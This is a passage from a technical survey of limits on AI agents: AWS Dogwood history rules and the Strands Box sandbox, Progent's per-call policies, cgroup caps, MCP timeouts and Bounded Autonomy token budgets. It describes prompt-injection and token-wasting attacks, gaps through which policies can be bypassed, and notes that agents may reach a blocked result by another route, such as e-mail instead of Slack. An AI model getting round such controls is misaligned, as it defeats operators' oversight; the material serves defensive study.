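- `count_distinct_within` counts different values, such as the number of people an agent has e-mailed.
- `sum_within` keeps a running total, such as the money an agent has transferred.

Rules that limit totals can fail when an agent makes several calls at once. AWS gives the example of a $5,000 limit and three simultaneous transfers of $2,000. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when the gateway checks each one, so all three go through and $6,000 leaves the account. If the rule adds up requested transfers, the third brings the total above the limit and the gateway blocks it. Counting requests may include transfers that later fail, which could block legitimate ones, but this is the safer error when the purpose is to limit losses.

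### Rules about earlier actions

A sequence of calls can be harmful even if every call and every total looks normal. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary private bank, whose agent looks up clients, fetches prices and trades on behalf of an adviser. The bank sets seven rules:

- The agent must fetch the client's profile and then load the portfolio before it trades.
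- The portfolio number in a trade must match one returned with the client's profile, so that neither a model error nor a planted instruction can substitute another client's.
- The agent must have fetched the market price within the last minute.
- Trades in one session may not exceed $60,000 in total.
- Each trade above $25,000 needs the adviser's approval, and one approval covers one trade.
- The agent may not buy a security and then sell it at a loss in the same session.
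- After 15 minutes without any interaction with the adviser, the agent can read but no longer trade or rebalance the portfolio.

The gateway applies these rules by retrieving the session's history, checking the new call against it and adding the result if the call succeeds. It identifies a session by the user's identity and a session ID in the request's header. If the header is missing, the gateway generates a new ID and the session starts with an empty history.

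An empty history is dangerous for a cap because the $60,000 total starts again from zero, so the agent must not be able to choose its own session ID. A rule that requires an earlier step is still safe, because the gateway refuses the call when the history doesn't contain that step. AWS recommends keeping sessions as narrow as possible because the gateway can handle only one authorisation request per session at a time, but narrower sessions reset the caps more often.

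Rules of this kind are hard to write correctly. In a copy of the AWS article on the website of HKU SPACE, a Hong Kong college, several sample rules don't match their descriptions. The rule for the $60,000 cap adds up a cost recorded with price lookups instead of trades. The rule on portfolio numbers compares client profile numbers and never checks the portfolio. Anyone who copied these two rules would get neither of the protections the article describes.

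The history of calls also has to be trustworthy. According to InfoQ, AWS warns that a Dogwood system needs reliable timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage, and must keep each customer's history separate. The stored calls may contain sensitive data, so the organisation has to decide how long to keep them. Checks can take longer as the history grows. Errico and colleagues expect policy checks in general to add little delay compared with the time the model takes, but they give no measurements.

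Another drawback of history conditions is the loss of formal analysis. Because Cedar's decisions don't depend on history, software can prove general facts about a set of Cedar policies without testing every case. AWS's tools for this don't work on Dogwood's history conditions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. An organisation might therefore keep its most important prohibitions in plain Cedar rules and use history only where it has to.

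AWS has since tried to make policies easier to write. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a service, in preview since December 2026, in which a language model drafts policies from a company's procedures, security standards and logs of tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and any way for the agent to reach resources outside its approved access. Before accepting a change, the team can see which recorded calls it would block. This could reveal a rule that blocks legitimate work, but it can't test the rule against an attack that isn't in the records. It is also unclear how far the automated reasoning covers history-dependent rules, given the limits of Cedar's analysis tools.

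### How Strands Box combines a sandbox with rules

Strands Box, which AWS released as a developer preview in October 2026, puts an agent in a sandbox and applies Dogwood rules to what it does there. It runs on Macs with Apple silicon, and AWS plans to support Linux. The sandbox uses Seatbelt, like Claude Code's, and routes the agent's actions through four checkpoints:

- **A shell interpreter** handles the agent's commands.
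- **A Python interpreter** runs the code it writes.
- **A broker for MCP servers** passes on its tool calls.
- **A network gateway** handles its internet traffic.

According to Help Net Security, Brooker says the sandbox is meant to ensure that "the policy layer is the only way out of the box". Each checkpoint submits actions to a local policy engine, which denies any action that no rule permits.

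All four checkpoints write to one event history, so a rule can connect actions that use different tools. For example, a rule can block outgoing web requests after the agent reads a file from a customer-data directory, whether it uses a shell command or a Python script to read the file. With separate histories, the rule couldn't detect that the agent had read the file with a shell command and then sent the data with a Python script. However, the rule doesn't check whether a request contains customer data, so an agent that reads a customer's file to answer a question would then be unable to look up public documentation.

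The network gateway also protects API keys, which online services use to identify callers. The agent holds only a placeholder for each configured key, and the gateway substitutes the real key as the request leaves. If a planted instruction tricked the agent into printing its environment variables, the output would contain only placeholders for those keys.

In AWS's demonstration, an agent that responds to technical incidents is allowed to post to the messaging service Slack at most three times in ten minutes. A fourth attempt returns an HTTP 403 (forbidden) error with the name of the rule that blocked it, so the agent can wait. If it got only a generic error, it might assume that Slack was down and keep retrying.

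A clear refusal may also help an agent get around the rule. Errico and colleagues warn that agents may retry a blocked operation by another route, even without an attacker, because they are trying to finish the task. An agent that can't post to Slack might send the same alert by e-mail. Denying operations by default limits this, since the other route also needs a rule permitting it, but policy writers still have to consider which permitted tools can have the same effect as a blocked one.

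Brooker acknowledges that Strands Box has more code that must work correctly than a simple sandbox does, including two interpreters and software that intercepts network protocols. A bug in this code could let an agent bypass the policy. AWS wrote the code in Rust, a language designed to prevent many memory errors, and tested it with large numbers of malformed inputs, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

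He also concedes that Dogwood policies can be hard to read and write. He says that leading coding agents already write them well, and AWS supplies instructions to help agents do so. But a person still needs to be able to review the policies, which is harder when they are difficult to read.

The third drawback is that some file access bypasses the policy engine. In Strands Box's configuration, users can give the agent direct access to files, and the operating system then enforces that access. Reads and writes to those files don't reach the policy engine or enter the event history. If a user grants access to the customer-data directory this way, the rule that blocks web requests after a read may never take effect, because the history contains no read. To apply a rule to a file, the user has to leave the file off the direct-access list and make the agent reach it through the interpreters.

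### An experiment with rules on each call

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) measures how checking every tool call in software affects attacks and ordinary tasks. Its policies are rules that allow or forbid a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. The software checks the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches neither. By default, the agent gets a message that explains the refusal, repeats the user's task and suggests trying other tools or arguments.

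The right policy depends on the task, so a language model writes a new one for each request. It drafts the first version from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside content. The policy may need to change as the agent learns more, but an attacker may control what the agent reads. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one. It applies the change automatically if it is a narrowing, meaning that the new policy allows no call that the old one refused. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that can decide whether one set of logical conditions implies another, makes the comparison without a language model.

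In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an e-mail from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that e-mail. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes expanding the policy to include the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. When the agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`, the model narrows the policy to allow posts only to that recipient. One recent message contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If this instruction leads the model to propose adding the `send_email` tool, the solver detects another expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

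Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks with planted instructions. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and ASB has ten other agent scenarios. In the main tests, GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, ran the agent and wrote the policies. The researchers wrote rules by hand to allow harmless read-only tools in AgentDojo, but added no rules of their own in the main ASB test. They approved every policy expansion automatically to simulate a careless user.

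| Test | Who wrote or reviewed the policy | Successful attacks without Progent | Successful attacks with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, main test | GPT-4o, with hand-written read-only permissions | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, first policy never updated | GPT-4o, with hand-written read-only permissions | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, every expansion reviewed | GPT-4o, with review by a careful person | 39.9% | 0% |
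| AgentDojo, agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| ASB, main test | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| ASB, manual rules | The researchers | 70.3% | 0% |

According to Shi and colleagues, agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it in both main tests. When other models ran the agent, task success stayed the same or fell slightly. During attacks, agents completed more tasks with Progent because they could continue the user's task after a refusal.

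The experiment also compared Progent with a defence that uses a model to select the tools a task needs and removes the others. With this defence, more attacks succeeded and the agent completed fewer tasks than with Progent. Tasks failed when the defence removed a tool they needed, and an attacker could use any remaining tool with any arguments. This is direct evidence that rules on arguments can be safer and less disruptive than rules on whole tools.

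The 1.0% figure measures how well GPT-4o wrote and revised policies. It doesn't test the solver's guarantee, because automatic approval lets every expansion take effect. Shi and colleagues also tried three kinds of attack on the policy updates, including planted instructions to permit the attacker's tools, and found only marginal increases in successful attacks. Automatically refusing all expansions gave the best security of the fully automatic settings, but it would prevent the agent in Alice's example from ever posting the summary.

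The 0% result with human review depends on a reviewer who never grants unrestricted use of sensitive tools and always rejects a malicious address. Real users may pay less attention, as Anthropic found with Claude Code's permission prompts. Progent would at least prompt them less often, because only 6% of policy updates in AgentDojo were expansions.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people often get wrong when writing them by hand. It also warns that updates based on malicious tool results may loosen the rules. The solver guards against such loosening only if someone refuses the bad expansions. It can't catch errors in the old policy, because it only compares the new policy with it. In ASB, most of the remaining successful attacks used tools whose names and descriptions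 were so close to those of legitimate tools that GPT-4o permitted them.

The researchers also moved AgentDojo's tools to MCP servers and tested Progent with existing agent software, including LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK. About 1% of attacks succeeded in these tests. Users can add Progent as a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers without changing the agent's code, but the proxy can't check tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those by adding Progent to the agent's code.

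All these results exclude two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Shi and colleagues considered them unrealistic and outside Progent's scope, since an attacker who controls the hotel information could simply falsify it. These attacks also lead to a booking call, which the user's task requires, so a rule that permits the task would normally permit the attack.

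## The case for hard limits on time, memory and spending

A file server may spend all night searching a folder that a policy allows it to search. Neither a sandbox nor a rule on operations would stop the search, because the call is permitted and every file the server opens is inside the sandbox. A server can also use up the memory of a machine it shares with other programs, or return so much text that the user pays for hundreds of thousands of extra tokens.

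The argument for hard limits is that they work whatever causes a call to use too much. A limit of 30 seconds ends a search stuck in a loop, a search provoked by an attacker and a search through a folder that is simply enormous, so nobody has to foresee the particular bug or attack. The operator also knows the worst case in advance, because a call limited to 500 megabytes and 30 seconds can't use more than that. However, a hard limit applies to useful work as well as waste, so it also stops legitimate jobs that happen to be large. Much of the engineering in this area tries to let more of those jobs finish while keeping a hard limit.

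### Processor, memory and process caps

Linux applies these caps through control groups, or cgroups, sets of processes that the kernel measures and limits together. Containers also use them. A program that the server starts normally joins the server's group, so the caps cover it too. The Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2* describes the main settings, which all default to no limit.

| Setting | What it limits | What the kernel does at the limit |
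|---|---|---|
| `cpu.max` | Processor time in each short period | Pauses the processes until the next period |
| `memory.high` | Memory, as a soft limit | Slows the processes and tries to reclaim memory |
| `memory.max` | Memory, as a hard limit | Tries to reclaim memory, then kills a process |
| `pids.max` | Number of processes | Refuses to start another |

A processor cap only slows a program, because the system hands out processor time in small slices. If `cpu.max` allows 50 milliseconds in every 100, the program runs for half of each period and waits for the rest. A job that needs 40 seconds of one processor core then takes at least 80 seconds, so a tight cap can push a legitimate job past a 60-second timeout. The two limits therefore have to be set together.

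Memory is different because it holds data the program may need again. When a group of processes reaches its hard memory limit, the kernel first looks for memory it can recover safely, such as cached copies of files on disk. If it can't recover enough, it invokes the out-of-memory killer, which ends a process in the group and frees its memory. Making the program wait wouldn't help, because it would keep its memory while waiting.

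Kubernetes uses the same kernel features. According to its *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*, Kubernetes never terminates a container for using too much processor time, but the kernel may kill a process that exceeds the container's memory limit. The kill can come slightly late, so a container may briefly exceed its memory limit.

The cap on processes guards against fork bombs, programs that keep starting copies of themselves. Each copy can be tiny, so the machine may reach its own limit on processes before the group reaches its memory limit.

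None of these settings limits the size of a tool's result. The server sends the result to the host, which holds it in memory outside the server's cgroup before passing it to the model. The host or a gateway therefore needs a separate cap on output size. It also has to tell the model when it has shortened a result, or the model may treat part of a file as the whole file.

### Guaranteed allocation and hard limit

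For each resource, an operator can set a guaranteed allocation, which the system reserves for a program, and a hard limit, which is the most the program may use. In Kubernetes, these are the request and the limit. One Kubernetes example gives a container a memory request of 64 mebibytes and a limit of 128.

The guaranteed allocation takes up capacity even when the program is idle. Kubernetes adds up the guaranteed allocations on a machine and won't place another container there if the total would exceed the machine's capacity. The hard limit doesn't count towards this total. A machine with 8 gibibytes of memory could accept 128 of the containers in the example, if we ignore the memory the system itself needs. If all of them rose to their hard limits at once, they would need 16 gibibytes, and Kubernetes would probably evict containers that were using more than their guaranteed allocation.

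Setting the two amounts equal avoids this risk but wastes memory, and it wastes more with agents than with most programs. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 144 runs of Claude Code on programming tasks, 111 with one model and 33 with another. The agent's own software used a steady 185 megabytes or so. Test suites and package installations pushed the total to between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes, usually for only a second or two. In the most extreme run, memory peaked at 4,060 megabytes and averaged 264, a ratio of 15.4 to 1.

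A single hard limit suits this pattern poorly. If the operator sets it at the peak and reserves that much memory, over 90% goes unused in a run like the extreme one. If the limit is near the average, the kernel kills the agent's work at the first large test. Past runs are a poor guide to the right limit, because peak memory varied about twentyfold between tasks. Agents also tend to repeat failed tests, and in the worst case Zheng and colleagues found, earlier attempts had left 502 megabytes unreleased. A limit that was high enough for the first attempt may then be too low for a later one.

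In these experiments the agent ran in the same container as its tools, so a kill could also destroy the agent's conversation with the model. An MCP host normally runs separately from its tool servers. If the kernel kills a server, the host still has the conversation and can restart the server, but the server loses any unfinished work.

Zheng and colleagues propose limiting each command instead of the whole container. Their prototype puts every shell command in its own temporary cgroup. Before a command starts, the agent can declare whether it expects to need a lot of memory, and the system sets a soft limit to match. When memory runs short, the kernel slows or freezes the less important commands first. If it still has to kill one, the agent gets a message with the peak memory use and a suggestion to try something smaller, such as running fewer tests.

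To test the kernel part, the researchers replayed three recorded runs that together needed about 1,233 megabytes of memory on a machine with 1,100 available. Without the prototype, the kernel killed one of the three. With it, all three finished, and the most important one took 2.8% longer. The replay shows that slowing programs can replace some kills, but not that agents would choose smaller commands, because recorded runs can't respond to messages. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a group may exceed a soft limit under extreme conditions, so an operator who needs a firm ceiling still has to set a hard limit, `memory.max`, above the soft one.

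A program can also get less than its hard limit when other sandboxes are busy. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks for ten processor cores to measure how fast a program runs. If other sandboxes leave it only six, the program looks slow, and the agent may start rewriting code that has nothing wrong with it. The researchers repeated ten tool calls ten times each with three different allocations. Smaller allocations made the calls slower and their timings more erratic. Shortages can also change benchmark scores.

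Reserving the full amount for every agent would prevent this but is expensive, because the reserved processors and memory sit idle while the agent waits for the model. In Li and colleagues' tests on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, processors and memory made up 16.4% of the total cost with the model GPT-6 Sol and 74.2% with GPT-6 Luna. TideSand instead delays a tool call until the machine has enough free capacity for it. They report that a machine completes 3.8 to 10 times as much work this way as with fixed reservations, and that tool calls still run at their proper speed. The delay comes before the tool starts, so it doesn't count towards the tool's own timeout, but it does count towards any deadline on the whole run.

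### MCP's rules on timeouts

A server waiting for a reply that will never come needs a time limit, because it uses too little memory and processor time to reach the caps on either. The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation*, part of the 2026-07-28 revision, recommends a timeout on every request to prevent hung connections and exhausted resources. It also recommends that development kits let programmers set a different timeout for each request, because reading a file takes much less time than compiling a large program.

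When the timeout expires, the client should cancel the request and stop waiting. With a remote server, the client closes the HTTP response stream for that request, and the server must treat this as a cancellation. With a local server, all requests share one channel, so the client has to send a cancellation message with the request's number. If the reply is already on its way, the client should ignore it.

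A server that receives a cancellation message should stop the work, free the resources and send no reply. It may ignore the message if the operation can't be cancelled, so work can continue after a timeout. In the Model Context Protocol's Ruby development kit, for example, a long-running tool has to check for cancellation itself, according to the kit's *Cancellation* page.

The client can also kill a local server. *Lifecycle*, from the preceding revision of the Model Context Protocol, recommends first closing the server's input and then asking it to exit. Killing the server ends every call it was handling, including any that were going well. Its subprocesses may survive, but on Linux, a host that put the server in a cgroup can kill the whole group with one command.

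The protocol also allows for long jobs. The client may restart its clock each time the server sends a progress notification, which makes the clock an idle timeout that expires only after a period without notifications. To limit the damage from a misbehaving server, the protocol recommends that clients "always enforce a maximum timeout, regardless of progress notifications". This maximum timeout runs from the start of the call.

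Both timeouts are only recommendations, and even sample code can omit one. *Protocol features*, a guide to version 1 of the Model Context Protocol's TypeScript development kit, shows a call with a 30-second timeout that restarts on progress, but the example sets no maximum timeout.

### Two timeouts on one call

Suppose a client sets an idle timeout of 60 seconds and a maximum timeout of 300 seconds. An honest server needs 480 seconds to convert a large video and reports progress every 30 seconds. Each report resets the idle timeout, so it never expires. The maximum timeout expires at 300 seconds, and the client cancels the job when it is five-eighths done.

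A second server is stuck in an endless loop that also sends a progress report every 30 seconds. The client cancels this call at 300 seconds too. Until then, both servers send the client the same kind of message at the same intervals. The reports could include a percentage, but the stuck server can make that number rise as well.

| Client's settings | Server that hangs in silence | Honest job of 480 seconds | Endless progress reports |
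|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds, no restart | Cancels at 60 s | Cancels at 60 s | Cancels at 60 s |
| 60 seconds, restarting on progress, no maximum | Cancels at 60 s | Job finishes at 480 s | Never cancels |
| 60 seconds, restarting, maximum of 300 | Cancels at 60 s | Cancels at 300 s | Cancels at 300 s |
| 60 seconds, restarting, maximum of 600 | Cancels at 60 s | Job finishes at 480 s | Cancels at 600 s |

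The idle timeout catches a silent server early, so the client can set a much longer maximum. It does not stop a stuck server that keeps sending progress reports. Raising the maximum from 300 to 600 seconds lets the legitimate job finish, but it also doubles the time the stuck server can waste. No combination of the two timeouts can let that job finish and also stop the stuck server before 480 seconds.

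### Limits on a whole run

A limit on each call doesn't limit the agent's whole run. An agent allowed to make 400 tool calls, one after another, of up to 120 seconds each can run for 13 hours and 20 minutes without any call exceeding its timeout. An agent that keeps retrying a failing tool can come close to this even if no server is malicious.

The figures of 400 calls and 120 seconds come from *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a system for limiting what a whole run can consume. It also sets a deadline of 2,100 seconds (35 minutes) for the run. Within that time, only 17 consecutive calls could use their full 120 seconds, but an agent could still make all 400 calls if they averaged about five seconds each.

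A deadline doesn't limit spending very well, because model calls are often the largest cost of a run, and a call that takes a few seconds can be expensive. Model providers charge for each token sent to the model and each token it writes. Each new request normally includes the conversation so far, so the user pays for a tool's result again with every later call. If a tool returns 10,000 tokens in a tenth of a second and the agent then makes 20 more model calls, that result alone adds 200,000 tokens to the bill.

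### Attacks that waste tokens

An attacker can exploit this without breaking into anything. Chen and colleagues call such attempts resource-exhaustion attacks and assume an attacker who can alter what tools return, including documents, database records and error messages. The attack succeeds if it makes the run cost far more than it should, even if the agent completes the user's task. They cite *Beyond Max Tokens* by Zhou and colleagues (2026), which reported costs per query up to 658 times higher than normal. They defend against three methods:

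- **Persistent context amplification.** The attacker adds useless text to the conversation along with instructions to keep complete records, so that the agent sends the text to the model again at every step.
- **Large tool output amplification.** One tool result contains a huge amount of repetitive text.
- **Error-induced loops.** The tool returns false errors, such as a timeout with advice to retry, and the agent repeats the call or makes a new plan without getting any further.

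A limit on the number of model calls gives only loose protection. Bounded Autonomy allows 100 calls per run, but one call can contain anywhere from a few thousand tokens to several hundred thousand, so the system counts tokens directly.

### One-time budgets

Before a run starts, a trusted program that Chen and colleagues call the Host divides the user's task into a fixed graph of subtasks, such as finding an order, checking that it qualifies for a refund and issuing the refund. The Host includes a gateway that handles every model and tool call. Each subtask has its own list of tools and token budget. The agent may plan freely within a subtask, but it can't add subtasks, since each new one would bring a new budget.

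A subtask gets its budget once, when the subtasks it depends on are complete. The Host decides whether they are complete by checking the business's own records, for example whether the order database shows a refund. Neither a tool result containing the word "completed" nor the agent's own claim counts as proof. At the end of a subtask, the Host replaces the conversation with a short set of confirmed facts, so useless text that an attacker planted in one subtask doesn't carry over to the next.

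The size of the budget comes from earlier runs without attacks. For each training task, the researchers found the subtask that needed the most tokens, and they set a baseline that covered 95% of the tasks. They then checked the baseline against tasks they had left out of the calculation and adjusted it. The final budget is:

budget = 1.02 × the larger of (adjusted baseline, maximum cost of the subtask's first model call)

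Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is an empirical estimate and doesn't guarantee that 95% of future tasks will fit within the budget. Their adjustment also needs at least 19 training tasks under the settings they chose. One of their five test domains had only three, and they don't explain how they set its budget.

### Reserving tokens before each call

Nobody knows the cost of a model call until the model finishes writing. If the gateway subtracted the cost only then, the last call could overshoot the budget, and several simultaneous calls could do so together, like the simultaneous transfers in AWS's example.

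Bounded Autonomy therefore sets aside the maximum cost before each call. The gateway counts the tokens in the request and adds the longest reply it allows, which is about 16,000 tokens for one of the models in the experiments. It sends the request only if the subtask's budget covers the sum. When the reply arrives, the gateway charges the actual cost and returns the rest to the budget.

Suppose a subtask has a budget of 30,000 tokens. The first request contains 4,000 tokens, and the gateway reserves 20,000 to leave room for a reply of up to 16,000. The model's reply is 1,000 tokens long, so the call uses 5,000 and leaves 25,000 in the budget. The second request contains 6,000 tokens because it includes the first exchange. The gateway reserves 22,000, the call uses 7,000, and 18,000 remain. A tool then returns a long document that raises the third request to 40,000 tokens. The gateway would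 have to reserve 56,000, which exceeds the remaining budget, so it doesn't send the request and the user pays nothing for the document.

The example also shows a drawback of the method. The first two calls used only 12,000 tokens but needed a budget of 27,000, because the budget had to cover the 5,000 tokens already used before the second call and the 22,000 to be reserved for it. Chen and colleagues measure this larger figure when they estimate budgets, because a budget based on actual use would interrupt normal work.

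Every token in the run's total allowance is always in one of five places:

total = spent + reserved + subtask budgets + unassigned + recovery pool

The gateway only moves tokens between these places and never creates any, so spending can't exceed the total. If a connection breaks and it's unclear whether a call took place, the gateway keeps the call's tokens reserved until it can confirm what happened, instead of resending the call.

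Tool calls that don't use the model cost no tokens, so separate limits apply to them. The paper lists these settings:

| Limit | Setting |
|---|---|
| Time for each tool call | 120 seconds |
| Time for the whole run | 2,100 seconds |
| Tool calls in a run | 400 |
| Model calls in a run | 100 |
| Longest model reply | 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, depending on the model |
| Recovery pool | 10% of the run's total tokens |
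| Recovery attempts in a run | 3 |

The token total varies with the model and the type of task. It does not include the fees of tools that charge for each use, such as a paid search service. Only the limit on calls applies to these tools, and 400 calls to an expensive one could still produce a large bill. An operator would need to keep a running total of the money spent on them, as AWS's Dogwood rules can.

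### A recovery pool that nobody can refill

A subtask may run out of tokens because of an attack or because it is unusually hard. Ending the run every time would throw away the subtasks already completed, but granting a new budget every time would let an attacker cause repeated interruptions and get a new budget after each one.

Bounded Autonomy sets aside 10% of the run's tokens at the start for recovery. All subtasks share this pool and the same three recovery attempts, and nothing refills either. Every attempt counts, whether or not it succeeds, and restarting the agent or renaming the subtask doesn't reset the count. Recovery can begin after a subtask exhausts its budget, after the gateway detects a loop of identical calls or repeated errors, or after certain temporary faults.

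The Host first checks what the interrupted calls did. If the business records show that a refund went through, the agent must not issue it again. If they show that it didn't, the agent may retry. If nobody can establish the outcome, the system forbids a blind retry. The Host then gives the agent a new conversation built from confirmed facts, leaving out the content the Host has isolated as suspicious.

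### What the token guarantee assumes

The ceiling on tokens holds only if several parts of the system are trustworthy. Chen and colleagues assume that no attacker controls the Host or the gateway and that every model and tool call goes through the gateway. The model provider must count tokens correctly and enforce the maximum reply length. If a provider charges for more than the gateway reserved, the gateway ends the run, but the money is already spent. The programs that connect tools to the gateway must enforce the time and size limits, and the business application must give the Host reliable records.

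A company that runs its own customer-service agent can arrange most of this, because it controls the passwords for the model and the tools and knows in advance what kinds of task customers will bring. These assumptions fit a personal coding agent much less well. Few programming tasks come with a fixed graph of subtasks or a database that records when each is done. A local tool server with the user's full rights could also find an access key on the disk and call a paid model directly, so a token budget at the gateway is reliable only if the server runs in a sandbox.

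### Results with and without attacks

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 test tasks from τ²-bench, in which agents use tools to help simulated customers of businesses such as airlines, shops and telephone companies. They used two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The comparison agent had the same graph of subtasks but no token budgets, completion checks or recovery.

The limits had little effect on success rates or token use in ordinary tasks. With Qwen, the agents with and without limits both completed 76% of tasks, and the limited agent used 0.2% more tokens. With DeepSeek, the limited agent completed 86% of tasks, compared with 83% for the other, and used 1.4% fewer tokens. Success rates rose on some types of task and fell on others. In the airline tasks, for example, success rose by ten percentage points with one model and fell by five with the other, but there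 were only 20 of these tasks, so ten points is a difference of two tasks.

The table gives the results with Qwen for each attack at its strongest.

| Attack | Tokens per task without limits | Tokens per task with limits | Change in task success with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | None |
| Persistent context: four insertions of 128 kibibytes | 274,700 | 212,800 | 14 points lower |
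| Large output: one result with 512 kibibytes of added text | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| Error loop: four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5 points higher |

The limits worked best against the oversized result, which raised the unprotected agent's token use about fivefold. They similarly cut DeepSeek's token use from about 720,000 to 186,000. A simple cap on the size of tool results might have prevented most of this waste, but Chen and colleagues didn't test one on its own, so these figures don't prove that the whole system is necessary.

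Against persistent context, the system used 22.5% fewer tokens but completed only 43% of tasks, while the unprotected agent completed 57%. An operator who mainly wants tasks completed might reasonably prefer to pay for the extra tokens.

The limited agent needed the recovery pool to complete most of its tasks. Averaged over all attack strengths with Qwen, it completed between 55% and 64% of tasks with the pool, depending on the attack, and between 21% and 31% without it. Budgets alone would therefore have let an attacker who could otherwise only waste money stop most of the work. The agents used less than 40% of the pool on average, so the improvement took few extra resources.

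The error attack was a weak test. It ended after at most four false errors, so even the unprotected agent used only about 22% more tokens than normal. The experiment therefore can't show how well the system handles a loop that would otherwise run for hours. The false timeouts also arrived without any real wait, so the results support the token budgets much more than the time limits. They also don't show how many legitimate jobs a 120-second timeout would cut off.

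## The case for longer limits and background tasks

An expired timeout shows only that no answer arrived in time. The request may never have reached the server, the server may still be working, or it may have finished and its reply may have been lost. In the first case the client should send the request again, in the second it should wait, and in the third it should fetch the result. An ordinary MCP tool call gives the client no way to tell these cases apart.

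*SEP-1686* (Bansal and Chang, 2025), a proposal to extend the protocol, described two problems with slow tools. A client couldn't request the status of a running call, and if the result got lost, it could only call the tool again. The examples came from Amazon and its customers. Drug researchers wanted to run jobs of several hours to analyse chemical libraries. Tools that modernise old code took minutes to hours, and Amazon's own test platform ran suites so long that a single call would time out on the client or the server.

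A short limit can waste more time than it saves. Suppose a job that is working normally needs 90 seconds, but the client waits only 60. An agent that tries three times spends 180 seconds and gets no result, while a single call with a longer limit would have returned one in 90. If the server doesn't stop when the client does, it may finish all three copies and do 270 seconds of work.

The case for waiting is much stronger when a tool is slow and has a lasting side effect, because an agent that gives up will be unsure whether the effect has already happened. The case is weak for quick lookups. If a weather request hangs, the agent can repeat it with little effort and without changing anything.

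### Limits from five seconds to an hour

Clients often wait between 30 and 60 seconds for a tool to answer, according to Microsoft's *How to build long-running MCP tools on Azure Functions* (2026). MCP's TypeScript development kit uses a 60-second limit by default. To change this, a developer has to set a different limit or enable an option that restarts the timer with each progress message.

In *Agent acp*, a 2026 thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user complained that tool calls from the command-line version of Cursor's agent failed after about 60 seconds. Cursor confirmed that this version used a fixed "SDK default" of 60 seconds, that users could not change it, and that the client would cut off a call at that limit even if the server kept sending progress messages. Cursor's reply doesn't name the SDK, but the figure matches the TypeScript SDK's default.

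In the Cursor editor, the limit was around 60 minutes, so the same tool on the same server had about 60 times as long to finish if the user started it from there. A server's author can't design around a limit that varies this much, because the server doesn't control which client calls it. Cursor suggested running slow tools from the editor, or changing them to quickly return a job number that the agent can use to check on the job later.

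### A calendar event created after the timeout

LiveKit, a framework for building voice agents, has a much shorter default. In *MCP tool timeout error even though tool calls succeed*, a discussion on LiveKit's community site, a developer described an agent that kept telling the user it had failed to create calendar events. The logs showed timeouts from the Google Calendar tools, but the events were in the calendar.

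The developer had already tried raising the timeout to 30 seconds. But LiveKit has one timeout for the HTTP connection and another for how long the client waits for a tool to respond, and the second was still at its default of five seconds. The reply recommended raising both.

The developer didn't report any duplicate events, but a retry could easily have created one. Suppose Google takes eight seconds to add an event. The client times out after five and reports a failure to the agent, but the event still appears three seconds later. If the agent has retried by then, the retry creates a second event, and each further attempt under the same limit adds another. A user who believes the agent's report may also enter the meeting by hand. An extra calendar entry is easy to delete, but a second refund costs money and a second e-mail can't be taken back.

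A limit of 30 seconds would prevent this mistake. It wouldn't help if the connection broke just after Google had created the event, since the client would again treat a successful call as failed. Longer limits make false failures rarer, but tools with lasting side effects also need a safe way to retry.

### How to retry without repeating the effect

The most reliable protection is a request identifier. Before the first attempt, the host creates a unique number for the intended action and sends it with the call. The server stores that number with the result. If another request arrives with the same number, the server returns the stored result without repeating the action. Comparing the arguments of the two calls wouldn't be enough, because a shop may owe one customer two refunds of $20.

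The host's software should create the number, since a model might write a new one for each attempt. The server has to save the number in the same database transaction as the refund. Otherwise, a crash between the two writes could leave a refund with no record of its number, and the retry would pay the customer again. When another company's service carries out the action, as in the calendar case, that service has to recognise the number too.

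If the server doesn't support identifiers, the agent can check before it retries. In the calendar case, it could search for an event with the same title and time. Bounded Autonomy checks business records before a retry in the same way. But the check can come too early. If the agent searches the calendar after six seconds and Google adds the event after eight, the search finds nothing and the retry creates a duplicate.

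To close that gap, the client has to stop the first attempt before checking, and the cancellation has to reach the process doing the work. The client sends it to the tool server, which may have handed the job to a subprocess or an online service. Each has to pass the cancellation on. If the server only stops listening for the result, the job continues. Even a successful cancellation can't undo an event that already exists.

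A careful client therefore cancels the call, waits for confirmation that the work has stopped, and checks whether the action took place before repeating the call with the original identifier. These steps take longer than an immediate retry, which makes them pointless for a read-only tool, but the delay is worthwhile for a bank transfer.

### Timeouts in two collections of MCP faults

Two research groups have classified faults that developers reported in MCP servers. For *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026), Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues began with 473 actively maintained GitHub projects and chose the 200 with the most fault reports. They searched those reports for MCP terms, inspected 2,016 discussions by hand and confirmed 833 as faults in running servers. Two researchers then sorted the faults into 11 categories and 27 subcategories.

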